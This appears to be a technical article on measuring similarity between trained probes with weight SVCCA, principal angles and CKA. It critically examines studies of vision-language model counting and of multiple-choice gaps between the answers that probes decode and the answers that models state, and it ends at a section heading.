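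The French mathematician Camille Jordan described the principal angles between subspaces in 1875, and the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlations in 1936. In 1973 Åke Björck and Gene Golub published numerical methods for computing the angles. They noted that calculating a small angle from its cosine is inaccurate, because the cosine hardly changes near 0 degrees. Weight SVCCA avoids this problem because it averages the cosines directly. However, equal changes in cosine don't correspond to equal changes in angle. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to about 11 degrees, 0.9 to about 26 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees.

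The two yes-or-no probes from the previous section, which always make the same predictions, are small enough to work through by hand. The first has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the second has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

For the first probe, the SVD gives the orthonormal directions (1, 1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. For the second, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are already orthonormal. Keeping both directions for each probe, so that k = 2, the dot products are:

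| | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2)/√6 | 1/√6 | 1/√6 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 1/√2 | −1/√2 |

This table is M. Its two rows are at right angles because their dot product is 1/√12 − 1/√12 = 0, so the singular values are the lengths of the rows. The first row has length √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the second has length √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. The cosines of the principal angles are therefore 1 and about 0.58, and the angles are 0 and about 55 degrees.

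The angle of 0 degrees comes from the line through (1, −1, 0), which lies in both planes. The other angle is the tilt between the planes. The score is (1 + 0.58)/2, or about 0.79.

So two probes that always agree don't get a perfect score, because of the softmax shift. Subtracting the average row from each weight matrix leaves both probes reading only the line they share, so with k = 1 the score is 1.

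The example also shows that the lowest possible score can be above zero. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their score cannot fall below 0.5. More generally, two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space share at least 2k − d dimensions when 2k is greater than d.

Averaging the cosines loses information. Two planes in a larger space can share one line and have a second angle of 90 degrees, or they can have two angles of 60 degrees, and the mean cosine is 0.5 either way. The probes read one direction in common in the first case and none in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists the mean and the mean squared correlation as the standard choices. The mean square separates these two cases, giving 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, but it gives the same value for other cases that differ.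 Reporting all k cosines keeps these differences visible and takes little space for a probe with nine outputs.

### Choosing k

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026), which applies the SVD to probe weights, notes that the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix cannot exceed the probe's number of outputs. This sets an upper limit on k.

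If k equals the rank, the SVD drops nothing and only provides an orthonormal basis, so any other method of finding one would give the same score. Weight SVCCA is then unaffected by invertible mixing of the probe's rows, just as CCA on activations is unaffected by invertible mixing of the neurons.

If k = 1, M is a single number, the cosine between the strongest directions of the two probes. A singular value can't be negative, so the score is the absolute value of that cosine. A probe with a single row allows only k = 1.

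A softmax probe with nine classes has at most eight dimensions that affect its output, and with an L2 penalty its ninth singular value is zero at the optimum. An SVD program can still return a ninth direction, but it can be any direction orthogonal to the other eight. Two nearly identical probes could then have eight cosines close to 1 and a ninth close to 0, for a score of about 0.89. Without a penalty, the ninth dimension may reflect the starting weights. Subtracting the average row and keeping k at 8 or below avoids both problems.

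When k is below the rank, the strengths of the directions decide which ones enter the score. This can make the score unstable when strengths are equal or close. In the worked example, both directions of the second probe have strength 1, so with k = 1 an SVD program could return any direction in the probe's plane as the strongest, and the score could be anything from 0 to 0.58. Near-ties have a similar effect in practice, since a small change in the training data could swap two directions and change the score considerably.

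The SVD is also harder to justify for probe weights than for activations. In an activation matrix, directions with large singular values are those along which the hidden states vary a lot. In a weight matrix, they are those along which a step of fixed size has a large effect on the logits, but hidden states may vary little along them. If hidden states typically vary by 0.1 along one direction and by 10 along another, a weight of 50 on the first changes a logit by 5, while a weight of 2 on the second changes it by 20. Ranking by weight places the first direction above the second, even though the second contributes more to the logits.

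After the SVD truncation, SVCCA on probe weights counts every remaining direction equally. SVCCA on activations does the same, and projection-weighted CCA was introduced in response, but El-Shangiti and colleagues use an unweighted mean of the canonical correlations.

The paper doesn't report its value of k. The maximum k differs among its four types of probe, since a scalar linear probe has one row and a circular probe has two. A single k for all four would have to be 1, and if k varied, the scores of different probe types would not be directly comparable.

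### Rotating and stretching the hidden space

Rotating the coordinates of the hidden states does not change the score. If a rotation R turns every hidden state h into Rh, a probe can keep its outputs by rotating its weights the same way, which turns G into RG and O into RO. M then becomes GᵀRᵀRO, which equals GᵀO because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. Reflecting the hidden states, reordering their entries, or multiplying all the entries by the same number also leaves the score unchanged.

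Scaling some entries of the hidden states more than others does change the score. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a score of 0 because their directions are at right angles. If the second entry of every hidden state is multiplied by 10, keeping the outputs the same requires dividing each probe's second weight by 10, which gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine between these directions is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), so the score rises from 0 to about 0.98 even though each probe's outputs are unchanged.

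Raghu and colleagues present resistance to such changes as a strength of SVCCA, but weight SVCCA lacks it because the rows and columns have swapped roles. CCA on activations ignores any invertible mixing of the neurons, which are its variables, but it is sensitive to how much weight each input has. For example, including one picture a hundred times would generally change the canonical correlations. In weight SVCCA, the entries of the hidden state take the place of the inputs, so stretching one of them is like repeating a picture.

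The score depends on preprocessing. Standardising the hidden states divides each entry by its standard deviation, which changes the angles between the probes' weights. Scores from standardised and raw hidden states are therefore not interchangeable, even if both probes in each comparison use the same preprocessing. Dividing by standard deviations also ignores correlations between entries, but weighting the comparison by the full covariance of the hidden states would account for them.

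### The score expected by chance

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so unrelated probes should score close to 0. How close depends on k and d.

Let G hold k fixed orthonormal directions, and let O hold an orthonormal basis of a random k-dimensional subspace. Each entry of M is the dot product of a fixed unit vector g and a random unit vector o, which is the coordinate of o along g. In any orthonormal basis that includes g, the squares of the d coordinates of o add up to 1. These squares all have the same expected value because o is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected square of each entry of M is 1/d.

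M has k² entries, so their squares add up to k²/d on average. The sum of the squared entries of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. Dividing by the number of singular values gives:

expected mean squared cosine = (k²/d)/k = k/d

For random subspaces with k = 8 and d = 2,048, the expected mean squared cosine is k/d = 1/256, and its square root is 0.0625. The SVCCA score is about 0.05 for these subspaces because it is a plain mean of the cosines, which can't exceed their root mean square.

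For random planes in three dimensions, the formula gives 2/3, which a direct calculation confirms. One cosine is always 1. The other is the cosine between the planes' perpendiculars, which are random directions, so its square averages 1/3, and the mean of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3. The two planes in the worked example also have a mean squared cosine of exactly 2/3. By this measure, two probes that always make the same predictions are no more similar than two random planes are on average, which shows how much the softmax shift can distort the score in a small space.

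The other case is a subspace with half as many dimensions as the whole space. Aubrun (2021) proved in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* that the principal angles between two random subspaces of this size become evenly spread between 0 and 90 degrees as the dimension grows. The mean squared cosine over that range is 1/2, which matches k/d. The mean cosine is 2/π, so unrelated subspaces of this size would have an SVCCA score of about 0.64.

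The chance level therefore varies a great deal between types of probe. For hidden states with 2,048 entries, and keeping every meaningful dimension:

| Probe | k | Root mean square cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar linear | 1 | 0.022 |
| Circular | 2 | 0.031 |
| Logistic, nine classes | 8 | 0.0625 |
| MLP, first layer of 512 units | 512 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.2 would be roughly four times the chance level for the logistic probe but far below chance for the MLP, so it would be misleading to describe both only as "nearly orthogonal".

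The same formula explains why Gorbett and Jana needed a shuffled control. With 64 components and 10,000 inputs, unrelated data would give a root mean square correlation of about √(64/10,000), or 0.08, on the examples used to fit CCA. With 100 inputs, it would be about 0.8.

For trained probes, k/d is probably too low a baseline. The formula applies when every direction in the hidden space is equally likely, but training confines the weights to a smaller region. With the previous section's 936 training examples and 4,000-dimensional hidden states, an L2 penalty confines the weights to at most 936 dimensions. For k = 8, this raises the root mean square cosine expected by chance from 0.045 to at least 0.092. If the hidden states vary mostly along 100 directions and the probes read mainly those, the expected value is closer to 0.28.

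Researchers can estimate the baseline directly with a control like Gorbett and Jana's. They can shuffle the labels, train a probe on them with the same hidden states and settings, and compute its score against the ground-truth probe. Repeating this with many shuffles would show how high the score gets when the two probes' labels are unrelated.

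## Counting in vision-language models: correct count against stated count

A vision-language model answers text questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. These models often describe a scene well but miscount the objects in it. In July 2026, El-Shangiti and colleagues used weight SVCCA to investigate whether the models lack the correct count or encode it in directions that their answers don't depend on.

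### Four models and five sets of pictures

The tests covered InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion. Each model received a picture of one to nine objects and had to output only the number.

Four synthetic datasets each had 1,170 pictures, 130 for each count. The pictures showed non-overlapping circles, squares and triangles on a white background. The datasets differed in whether the objects in a picture shared a colour and whether they shared a shape. The researchers took a fifth dataset from CountBench, a real-world benchmark, and removed images with more than nine objects. They trained the probes on 80% of each synthetic dataset and half of the CountBench images, and tested them on the rest.

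The models' own accuracy, in per cent, varied widely:

| Pictures | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied colours, varied shapes | 26.5 | 34.6 | 71.5 | 79.3 |
| Varied colours, one shape | 29.8 | 39.9 | 71.9 | 92.3 |
| One colour, varied shapes | 24.2 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| One colour, one shape | 23.7 | 39.7 | 69.8 | 90.6 |
| CountBench | 40.2 | 51.3 | 72.9 | 79.9 |

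Random guessing among nine counts would be right about 11% of the time. A model's accuracy is also the share of pictures that have the same label for the ground-truth probe and the output probe, so the two probes' training labels were very similar for some models and very different for others.

### Probes borrowed from a study of arithmetic

The four probe types come from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. In later layers, the hidden states clustered by the first digit of the sum. Along the directions in which the hidden states varied most, these clusters lay roughly in a circle.

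The circular probe matches this layout. It has two rows of weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes

angle = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

digit = 10 × angle / 360°

where atan2 is the function that returns the angle of a point from its two coordinates. An angle of 108 degrees is three tenths of a full turn, so the probe's answer is 3.

The circular, logistic and MLP probes all predicted the model's first digit with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, and the correct first digit with over 90%. The scalar linear probe failed at every layer, probably because the eight clusters, for first digits 2 to 9, lie on a circle. Projecting a circle onto a line makes points from opposite sides overlap, so no single line can put the clusters in the right order.

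A probe could also succeed by doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by training MLP probes at layer 5 to recover the two numbers being added. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, depending on the digit, but probes for the sum worked well only in much deeper layers. If the sum probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available. Sun and colleagues still don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

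El-Shangiti and colleagues have no equivalent test for counting. They argue instead that the count must already be present in a simple form, because the logistic and circular probes do about as well as the MLP.

### Both counts are easy to decode

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained each type of probe at every layer, on the hidden state at the last text token, with three random seeds. They scored the probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The scalar linear probe was again unreliable, especially in later layers. The other three types exceeded 80% for both labels, except on InternVL2-1B, where output probes stayed at around 60–65%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, these three types were nearly perfect.

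Probes can often decode the correct count from models that usually state the wrong one. Ground-truth probes level off in earlier layers than output probes, so the researchers infer that the models encode the correct count well before determining their answer.

The output probes are harder to interpret. On pictures with varied colours and one shape, Qwen3-VL-8B is right 92.3% of the time, so a probe that read only the true count would predict the model's answer 92.3% of the time. Even for a weaker model, an output probe could read the true count and learn the model's usual mistake for each count, such as answering seven when there are eight objects. Its accuracy would then reveal little about how the model reaches its answer.

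A similar shortcut appeared in another experiment. Probes on the image encoder predicted whether the model would make a mistake, with high F1 scores. The researchers attributed this to crowded pictures, which look different from sparse ones and also cause more errors. An output probe could benefit from the same correlation.

### Scores differ by probe type

For each model, dataset, seed and probe type, El-Shangiti and colleagues computed the weight SVCCA score between the ground-truth probe and the output probe. Average scores were low for circular and MLP probes, and they describe the two probes in these cases as near-orthogonal. Scalar linear probes scored substantially higher, while logistic probes showed only limited alignment. The pattern was similar on CountBench.

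They conclude that the models encode the correct count but couple it only weakly to the subspace that drives the answer. This treats misalignment as a property of the model. If it were only that, the logistic and circular probes should give similar scores, because both decode the two counts well. They call the circular probe nonlinear, but it reads the hidden state only through two dot products, so its readout is as linear as a logistic probe's. The scalar linear probe has the highest scores even though it can't reliably decode the count.

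One possible explanation is that training determines the weights of some probes more tightly than others. If the scalar linear probe minimises squared error, its L2 penalty leaves a single best set of weights, while an unpenalised logistic probe can retain noise from its starting values. Training constrains the circular probe and the MLP even less. For example, the circular probe's answer depends on a point's angle but not its distance from the origin, so training can place the hidden states for "three" close to the origin or far from it without changing the answer. Many different planes could therefore work equally well.

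If this explanation is right, two circular probes trained for the same label would also score low. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the researchers trained every probe with three seeds, so they should already have most of the weights they need to make it.

The paper gives no chance level either, and circular probes may score low just because each reads only two directions. If a model encodes the count in eight dimensions and each circular probe uses a random plane within them, the expected mean squared cosine is 2/8. The typical score is then at most about 0.5, even though both probes read from the same eight-dimensional subspace. A low score for circular probes therefore doesn't show that the two counts occupy separate parts of the hidden space.

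### What the scalar and MLP scores measure

The scalar linear probe's score is closely tied to its labels. If the probe minimises squared error with an L2 penalty, its weights are a linear function of the labels. The model's answer equals the true count plus an error, so for probes at the same layer

w_output = w_true + w_error

where w_error holds the weights of a probe trained with the same settings to predict the error. If the errors are small or hard to predict from the hidden state, w_error is small and the score is close to 1. The score can also be high when the errors are large. Suppose a model always states half the true count, ignoring rounding. Then w_output is half of w_true, so the cosine is 1 even though every answer is wrong.

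The paper also doesn't specify which of the MLP's two weight matrices the researchers compared to get its score. It defines weight SVCCA for a linear classifier, which has a single weight matrix.

The second matrix connects the 512 hidden units to the counts, so its directions lie in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. Each MLP has its own units in an arbitrary order, so scores would tend to be low whatever the labels were. For random eight-dimensional subspaces of this 512-dimensional space, the root mean square cosine is √(8/512), or about 0.13.

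The first matrix maps the hidden state to the hidden units, so its directions lie in a space that both probes share. But keeping all 512 directions would rule out a score near zero for a small model. If the hidden state has 900 numbers, for example, two 512-dimensional subspaces must share at least 2 × 512 − 900 = 124 dimensions. Since the MLP scores are low, the researchers probably either kept only a few directions of the first matrix or compared the second matrix instead.

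### Probes from different layers

Each probe comes from its own best layer, so the two probes in a pair may not share hidden states. This would explain why an appendix figure plots activation SVCCA scores, which would all be 1 if both probes in every pair used the same hidden states.

The choice of layer may also be unstable. The ground-truth probes' accuracy levels off, so many layers are almost equally good, and small differences on the test pictures can determine which one is chosen. Two runs with different seeds could therefore lead to layers that are far apart.

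The low scores of some nearby pairs are good evidence that depth isn't the only cause, but El-Shangiti and colleagues don't say which types of probe produced them. Circular and MLP probes score low on average, so if they produced most of these low scores, depth could still account for much of the misalignment in logistic probes.

The appendix also breaks scores down by layer, model and dataset. Comparing the two probes layer by layer avoids the problem, and would be a better basis for the paper's conclusion than averages over probes that each come from their own best layer.

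### When the two sets of labels nearly coincide

On pictures with varied colours and one shape, Qwen3-VL-8B is wrong 7.7% of the time. If its accuracy on the 936 training pictures is similar, the two probes' labels differ for only about 72 of them. For InternVL2-1B, the labels differ for about 660.

Two logistic probes for Qwen3-VL-8B should therefore have similar weights, at least when they share a layer. If their SVCCA score is still low, training noise is the likely cause. If it is much higher than InternVL2-1B's, the score partly reflects how often the model is right, which accuracy already measures. The breakdown by model could distinguish these cases, but the paper discusses SVCCA scores averaged over all four models.

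Sun and colleagues avoided such differences in label agreement by choosing their examples. Gemma got only about 1% of sums wrong, so they selected 800 sums with a balance of right and wrong answers. Researchers could do the same for each vision-language model, since synthetic pictures are easy to generate.

Another control would be to shuffle the model's answers among pictures with the same true count, then train an output probe on the shuffled answers. This preserves how often the model answers seven when there are eight objects, but removes the connection between each mistake and its picture. If the real output probe agreed with the ground-truth probe much less than the shuffled one did, that would be evidence that the model's answers depend on something other than the true count, and that this information lies along different directions.

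### Steering with the ground-truth probe

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tested whether a ground-truth probe's directions can affect the model's answers. They used the logistic probe for InternVL2-1B at its best layer. If a picture had seven objects and the model said five, they subtracted the probe's row for five from its row for seven, scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u, and changed the hidden state to

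h + α × RMS(h) × u

where RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d, and α sets the strength of the push. They tried values of α from 5 to 65. As a control, they replaced u with a random direction.

On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% at moderate strength. On the two datasets where all objects in a picture had the same shape, it rose by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions had little effect at small α and reduced accuracy at large α.

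This is better evidence than probe accuracy that the model can use the direction, but the intervention is large. The push is α/√d times as long as the hidden state. If d is about 900, which is typical for a language model this small, α = 30 moves the hidden state by its own length. The direction also depends on the correct answer, which the researchers supply for each picture. Even so, the model was wrong on more than half the pictures in the best case.

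The formula also doesn't fully describe the procedure. When the model's original answer is correct, the two rows are identical and their difference is zero, so there is no direction to push in. If the researchers had left those pictures alone, accuracy could never have fallen below its starting level. But on pictures with one colour and varied shapes, it fell below that level at an α of around 45, so the procedure must have changed some correct answers.

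More importantly, the experiment tests the ground-truth direction but not whether it is misaligned with the output direction. The experiment's success counts against a strong version of the misalignment hypothesis, in which the model's answer doesn't depend on the ground-truth direction at all, because pushing along that direction would then have no effect. The result fits a weaker version, in which the answer depends on the direction too weakly to be correct without a large push.

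To test misalignment, researchers could push equally hard along the output probe's directions and see which directions influence the answer more. They could also push towards a chosen wrong count and check whether the model gives that count. This would test whether the direction has a specific effect, which is a more demanding test than whether it has more effect than a random direction. Using another model would also help, because the output probes predicted InternVL2-1B's answers less well than the other models' answers.

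The researchers also trained probes to detect errors and asked the model again when a probe predicted one, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

### A readout failure without misaligned directions

Other studies support the claim that models often encode quantities they fail to report. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs’ Reasoning* had already identified the output layer as the main source of counting errors. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, used synthetic Go boards with varying numbers of stones. They ruled out a failure of perception because linear probes on the image encoders could still separate quantities well beyond the range the models could count.

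In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) studied models that count repeated actions in videos, such as exercises. They made about 42,000 clips with 1 to 20 complete repetitions and trained linear probes on the final-layer vector that the model's output layer reads. The probe and the model's answer depended on the same hidden state, so a gap between them cannot be due to a difference in layers. The probes recovered the count substantially more accurately than the models reported it.

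Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested several models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Its answers were within one of the correct count for 62.9% of clips with 1 to 6 repetitions, but for only 4.9% of clips with 14 to 20. The failures came mainly from the output stage, where the answers concentrated on a few numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal caution that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it.

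A model can give certain numbers too often even when its ground-truth and output probes read the same direction. The biased network from the first section used the right direction but put the cut-off in the wrong place, and its two probes had a cosine of 1. A vision-language model that reads the count correctly but answers "five" too often could also have aligned probes. Evidence that the correct count is present but unreported therefore can't confirm that the two probes read different directions.

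A model's preference for certain numbers could also distort the SVCCA comparison. The synthetic datasets contain equal numbers of pictures for each true count, but a model may rarely answer eight or nine. The output probe would then have few examples for learning the rows for those answers. El-Shangiti and colleagues give rare classes more weight in training, which keeps the common classes from dominating the fit but doesn't add examples. Poorly estimated rows in the output probe would lower its agreement with the probe for the true count.

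### Whether the method is new

Researchers had used principal angles to compare trained probes for years before El-Shangiti and colleagues applied SVCCA to probe weights. Their score is a mean cosine of principal angles, so their claim to be the first may be true only of SVCCA by name.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained probes on a language model's hidden states to recover the grammatical structure of sentences in 11 languages. They measured the average principal angle between the probes' subspaces and tested each probe on the other languages. Probes tended to transfer better between languages with smaller angles, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 or 0.82, depending on the measure of success. El-Shangiti and colleagues could run a similar check by using the output probe to predict the correct count and testing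 whether its accuracy rises with the SVCCA score.

Two other studies came out months before the counting paper. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found ten directions that predict how well calibrated a model is and ten that predict the confidence it states. The two subspaces were nearly as far apart as random subspaces of the same size. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) compared probes for different kinds of meaning using the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, and found that most of their subspaces overlapped little.

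The comparison with random subspaces is easy to add. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, compares probes for two concepts in the same layer of the same model. It draws 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as the probes' subspaces and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest principal angles as a reference. The same procedure would give the counting paper a separate chance level for each type of probe.

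In the closest precedent, from September 2025, Park and colleagues measured principal angles between probes for the correct answer and probes for the model's own answer. The counting paper extends this comparison to vision-language models and adds a steering test of the ground-truth direction.

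## Multiple-choice questions: correct option against chosen option

Park and colleagues compared ground-truth probes with output probes on multiple-choice questions. They first posted their paper in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their study avoids some problems of the counting experiments because both probes in a pair read the same hidden states. They also removed the softmax shift from the weights and reported a chance level.

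### Agreement between the probe and the model

Park and colleagues tested their main models, the open-weight language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 11 benchmarks whose questions have three or four options. A model may favour an option because of its position or label, regardless of the question. To reduce this bias, the researchers tried 32 prompt formats and used the one that spread the model's answers most evenly.

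They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained both probes at every layer. For their main results, they used the layer with the most accurate ground-truth probe, considering only layers where the output probe was more than 85% accurate.

Their agreement measure is the share of questions on which the ground-truth probe's top option is also the option the model chooses. When they later compare benchmarks, they use 1 minus this share as the size of the knowledge-prediction gap. TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, has a large gap, while ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has almost none:

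| Per cent | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, ARC-Challenge | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 56.7 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 90.9 |
| Ground-truth probe's accuracy | 76.3 | 85.2 | 80.1 | 90.9 |
| Agreement | 62.1 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 98.5 |

A large gap can come from the probe's errors as well as from the model failing to use a correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama is right 32.6% of the time and its ground-truth probe is right 36.6% of the time. They disagree on 46.3% of the questions, a larger gap than on TruthfulQA. These figures imply that the probe is right and the model wrong on at most about 25% of the questions, so at least 21 of the 46 percentage points come from questions that the probe gets wrong.

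A small gap doesn't mean the model is accurate either. On the science and maths questions of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Llama is right only 54.7% of the time, but its answer matches its ground-truth probe's 91.1% of the time. The probe must therefore repeat at least four in five of the model's mistakes, even though its training labels were the correct answers.

Describing what a probe reads out as "knowledge" also requires caution, because a probe can learn patterns in a benchmark's correct answers from its training labels. In BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, the correct answer is often "undetermined". The model chose that option in 13–27% of cases, while the ground-truth probes chose it in 38–51%. Some of that difference may come from the probes learning that "undetermined" is often correct.

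*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On full test sets of maths questions, probes on other models' hidden states did as well as probes on the model's own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models. Much of the information these probes read may therefore be about the question and represented by many models, such as how hard the question is.

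### Measuring the angles

Park and colleagues centre the weights, then use the SVD to find an orthonormal basis. They keep every direction whose singular value is above rounding error, up to three for a four-option probe, so they don't have to choose k.

They then compute the principal angles as in weight SVCCA, but average the angles instead of their cosines. The cosine curve bends downwards between 0 and 90 degrees, so the mean cosine, which is the SVCCA score, can't exceed the cosine of the mean angle. If three angles average 80 degrees, the score would be about 0.17. If they average 60 degrees, it would be between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on how unequal the angles are.

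The researchers found the chance level by filling weight matrices with random numbers, centring their rows and measuring the principal angles between pairs of matrices. The mean angle across 100 samples was about 88.7 degrees.

The chance-level formula from the section on SVCCA gives nearly the same result. For two random three-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden space, the expected mean squared cosine is 3/4,096. Its square root is 0.027, the cosine of about 88.4 degrees. The mean angle should be slightly larger because the mean of the cosines is smaller than their root mean square. In three dimensions, the mean is about 82% of the root mean square, or 0.022, which corresponds to 88.7 degrees.

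Like the formula, this baseline probably understates how much unrelated trained probes overlap. It also can't show how closely two probes for the same label would match.

### Angles rise in later layers

Park and colleagues tracked the angles across layers on the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, which were TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles from BBH. In the early and middle layers, the mean angle between the ground-truth and output subspaces was about 60 to 80 degrees, so they overlapped more than random subspaces would. In the late layers, the angle rose sharply to nearly 90 degrees, close to the chance level. The pattern held for both models on all three benchmarks.

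The researchers conclude that the model encodes the correct answer and its own choice along different directions, and that the separation is greatest where the model settles on its answer. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues go further and say this separation is the structural cause of the gap.

Their second measure complicates this conclusion. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the index that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing layers, asks whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in a similar way. For each set, take the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting each column's average. This gives a table of how similar the inputs are to each other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is flattened into a vector. An equivalent formula avoids building the tables:

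CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the centred activation matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each matrix has a single column, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles the mean squared canonical correlation but weights each pair of directions by how much the activations vary along them. A direction that contains only faint noise therefore has little effect on the score.

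Park and colleagues project the hidden states onto an orthonormal basis for each probe's subspace, then apply CKA to the projections. Rotating either basis doesn't change CKA, so the result depends only on the two subspaces and the hidden states.

In the late layers where the angles were close to 90 degrees, CKA was between 0.4 and 0.8. The researchers estimated the chance level by comparing each probe's projections with projections onto random subspaces of the same size, which gave an average CKA of about 0.2 or less over 32 samples. So the two probes' subspaces were almost orthogonal, but the hidden states formed a fairly similar pattern in both.

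### How orthogonal directions can give similar scores

This can happen when hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose v, a and b are three directions at right angles to each other. Hidden states have a standard deviation of 20 along v and of 1 along a and b, and these variations are uncorrelated. Let two single-row probes read the directions

- g = 0.1v + 0.995a
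- o = 0.1v + 0.995b

The cosine between g and o is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the angle between them is 89.4 degrees. Yet the small component along v accounts for most of the variance in both scores, contributing 0.01 × 400 = 4 to each, while the rest contributes 0.99. The correlation between the scores is therefore 4/4.99, or about 0.80, and CKA is about 0.64.

Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. CKA shows that the two probes respond alike to hidden states that the model produces. The angle shows how their responses would differ if a researcher edited a hidden state. Moving the state a distance of 10 along g would raise the first probe's score by 10 and the second's by 0.1. A near-right angle is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the correct answer and its own choice separately on ordinary inputs.

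*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe for whether a maths problem is solvable and another for what the model says about its solvability. It uses the cosine between the probes' directions to judge whether the model represents the two separately, but here too the probes' scores could be strongly correlated even if the cosine is low.

Neither the angle nor CKA depends on which row belongs to which option. A more direct comparison correlates the ground-truth and output probes' logits for option 1 on the same questions, which accounts for both the row order and the variation of the hidden states. For Qwen, Park and colleagues found correlations of about 0.61–0.68 on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 0.97–0.99 on ARC-Challenge and the science and maths questions of MMLU. On large-gap benchmarks, the two logits clearly differ but are still substantially correlated.

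### Could the near-right angles come from training?

The rise towards 90 degrees may partly reflect how the probes were trained. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so hidden states tend to have larger norms in later layers, where small changes to a probe's weights can be enough to fit the labels. Without a penalty on the weights, much of each final matrix could come from its random starting values, and two probes would then be nearly orthogonal even if they were trained on the same labels. Their scores could still be correlated, as in the example above, if the learned parts of their weights lie along directions where hidden states vary a lot.

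The angle between two ground-truth probes trained with different seeds would test this, but Park and colleagues don't report it. To see how much data their method needs, they retrained both kinds of probe on random subsets of the training data with three seeds. They could compute a version of this angle from those weights.

Another measurement suggests that the output probes, at least, are not mostly noise. The model's output layer has a row of weights for each token, including option symbols such as A or B. The researchers centred the option symbols' rows and measured the angle between their subspace and the output probe's subspace. The angle was close to chance in the early and middle layers but fell to about 65–70 degrees in the late layers where they later edited hidden states. Leftover random weights would not tend to line up with the output layer, so the output probes must have learned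 a good part of their directions in those late layers.

The output probes therefore overlap with the model's output layer at the same depth where they barely overlap with the ground-truth probes, which favours the researchers' interpretation. But the ground-truth probes predict a harder label, so they could still be much noisier than the output probes, and that would also push the angle between the two kinds of probe towards 90 degrees.

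### Benchmarks with larger gaps have larger angles

If the angles were only noise, they should be largely unrelated to the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing the mean angle with the knowledge-prediction gap on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the angle at the layer where the ground-truth probe was most accurate.

Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the benchmarks on the two measures, was 0.976 for Llama. With eight benchmarks and no ties, this means the two orders differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.619 with a p-value of 0.106, so a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance.

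The Llama result is good evidence that the angle contains information about the probes. It is weaker evidence that misaligned subspaces cause the model's errors, because the angle and the gap should correlate somewhat whatever the model does with either subspace. The gap is the share of questions on which the ground-truth probe and the model choose different options. Since the output probe predicts the model's choice very accurately, the gap is close to the share of questions on which the two probes disagree, and probes with different weights tend to make different predictions.

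Depth may also contribute. The angle rises towards the last layers, and the researchers chose a separate layer for each benchmark, so benchmarks whose best layer came later could have larger angles. Measuring all eight benchmarks at the same few layers would remove this difference. The amount of training data could also matter, since probes trained on fewer questions have noisier weights.

A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the differences. It would be 0.976 whether the angles ranged from 20 to 90 degrees or from 85 to 88. In the second case, the probes would be nearly orthogonal even on benchmarks where they almost always agreed.

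### Editing the hidden state with KAPPA

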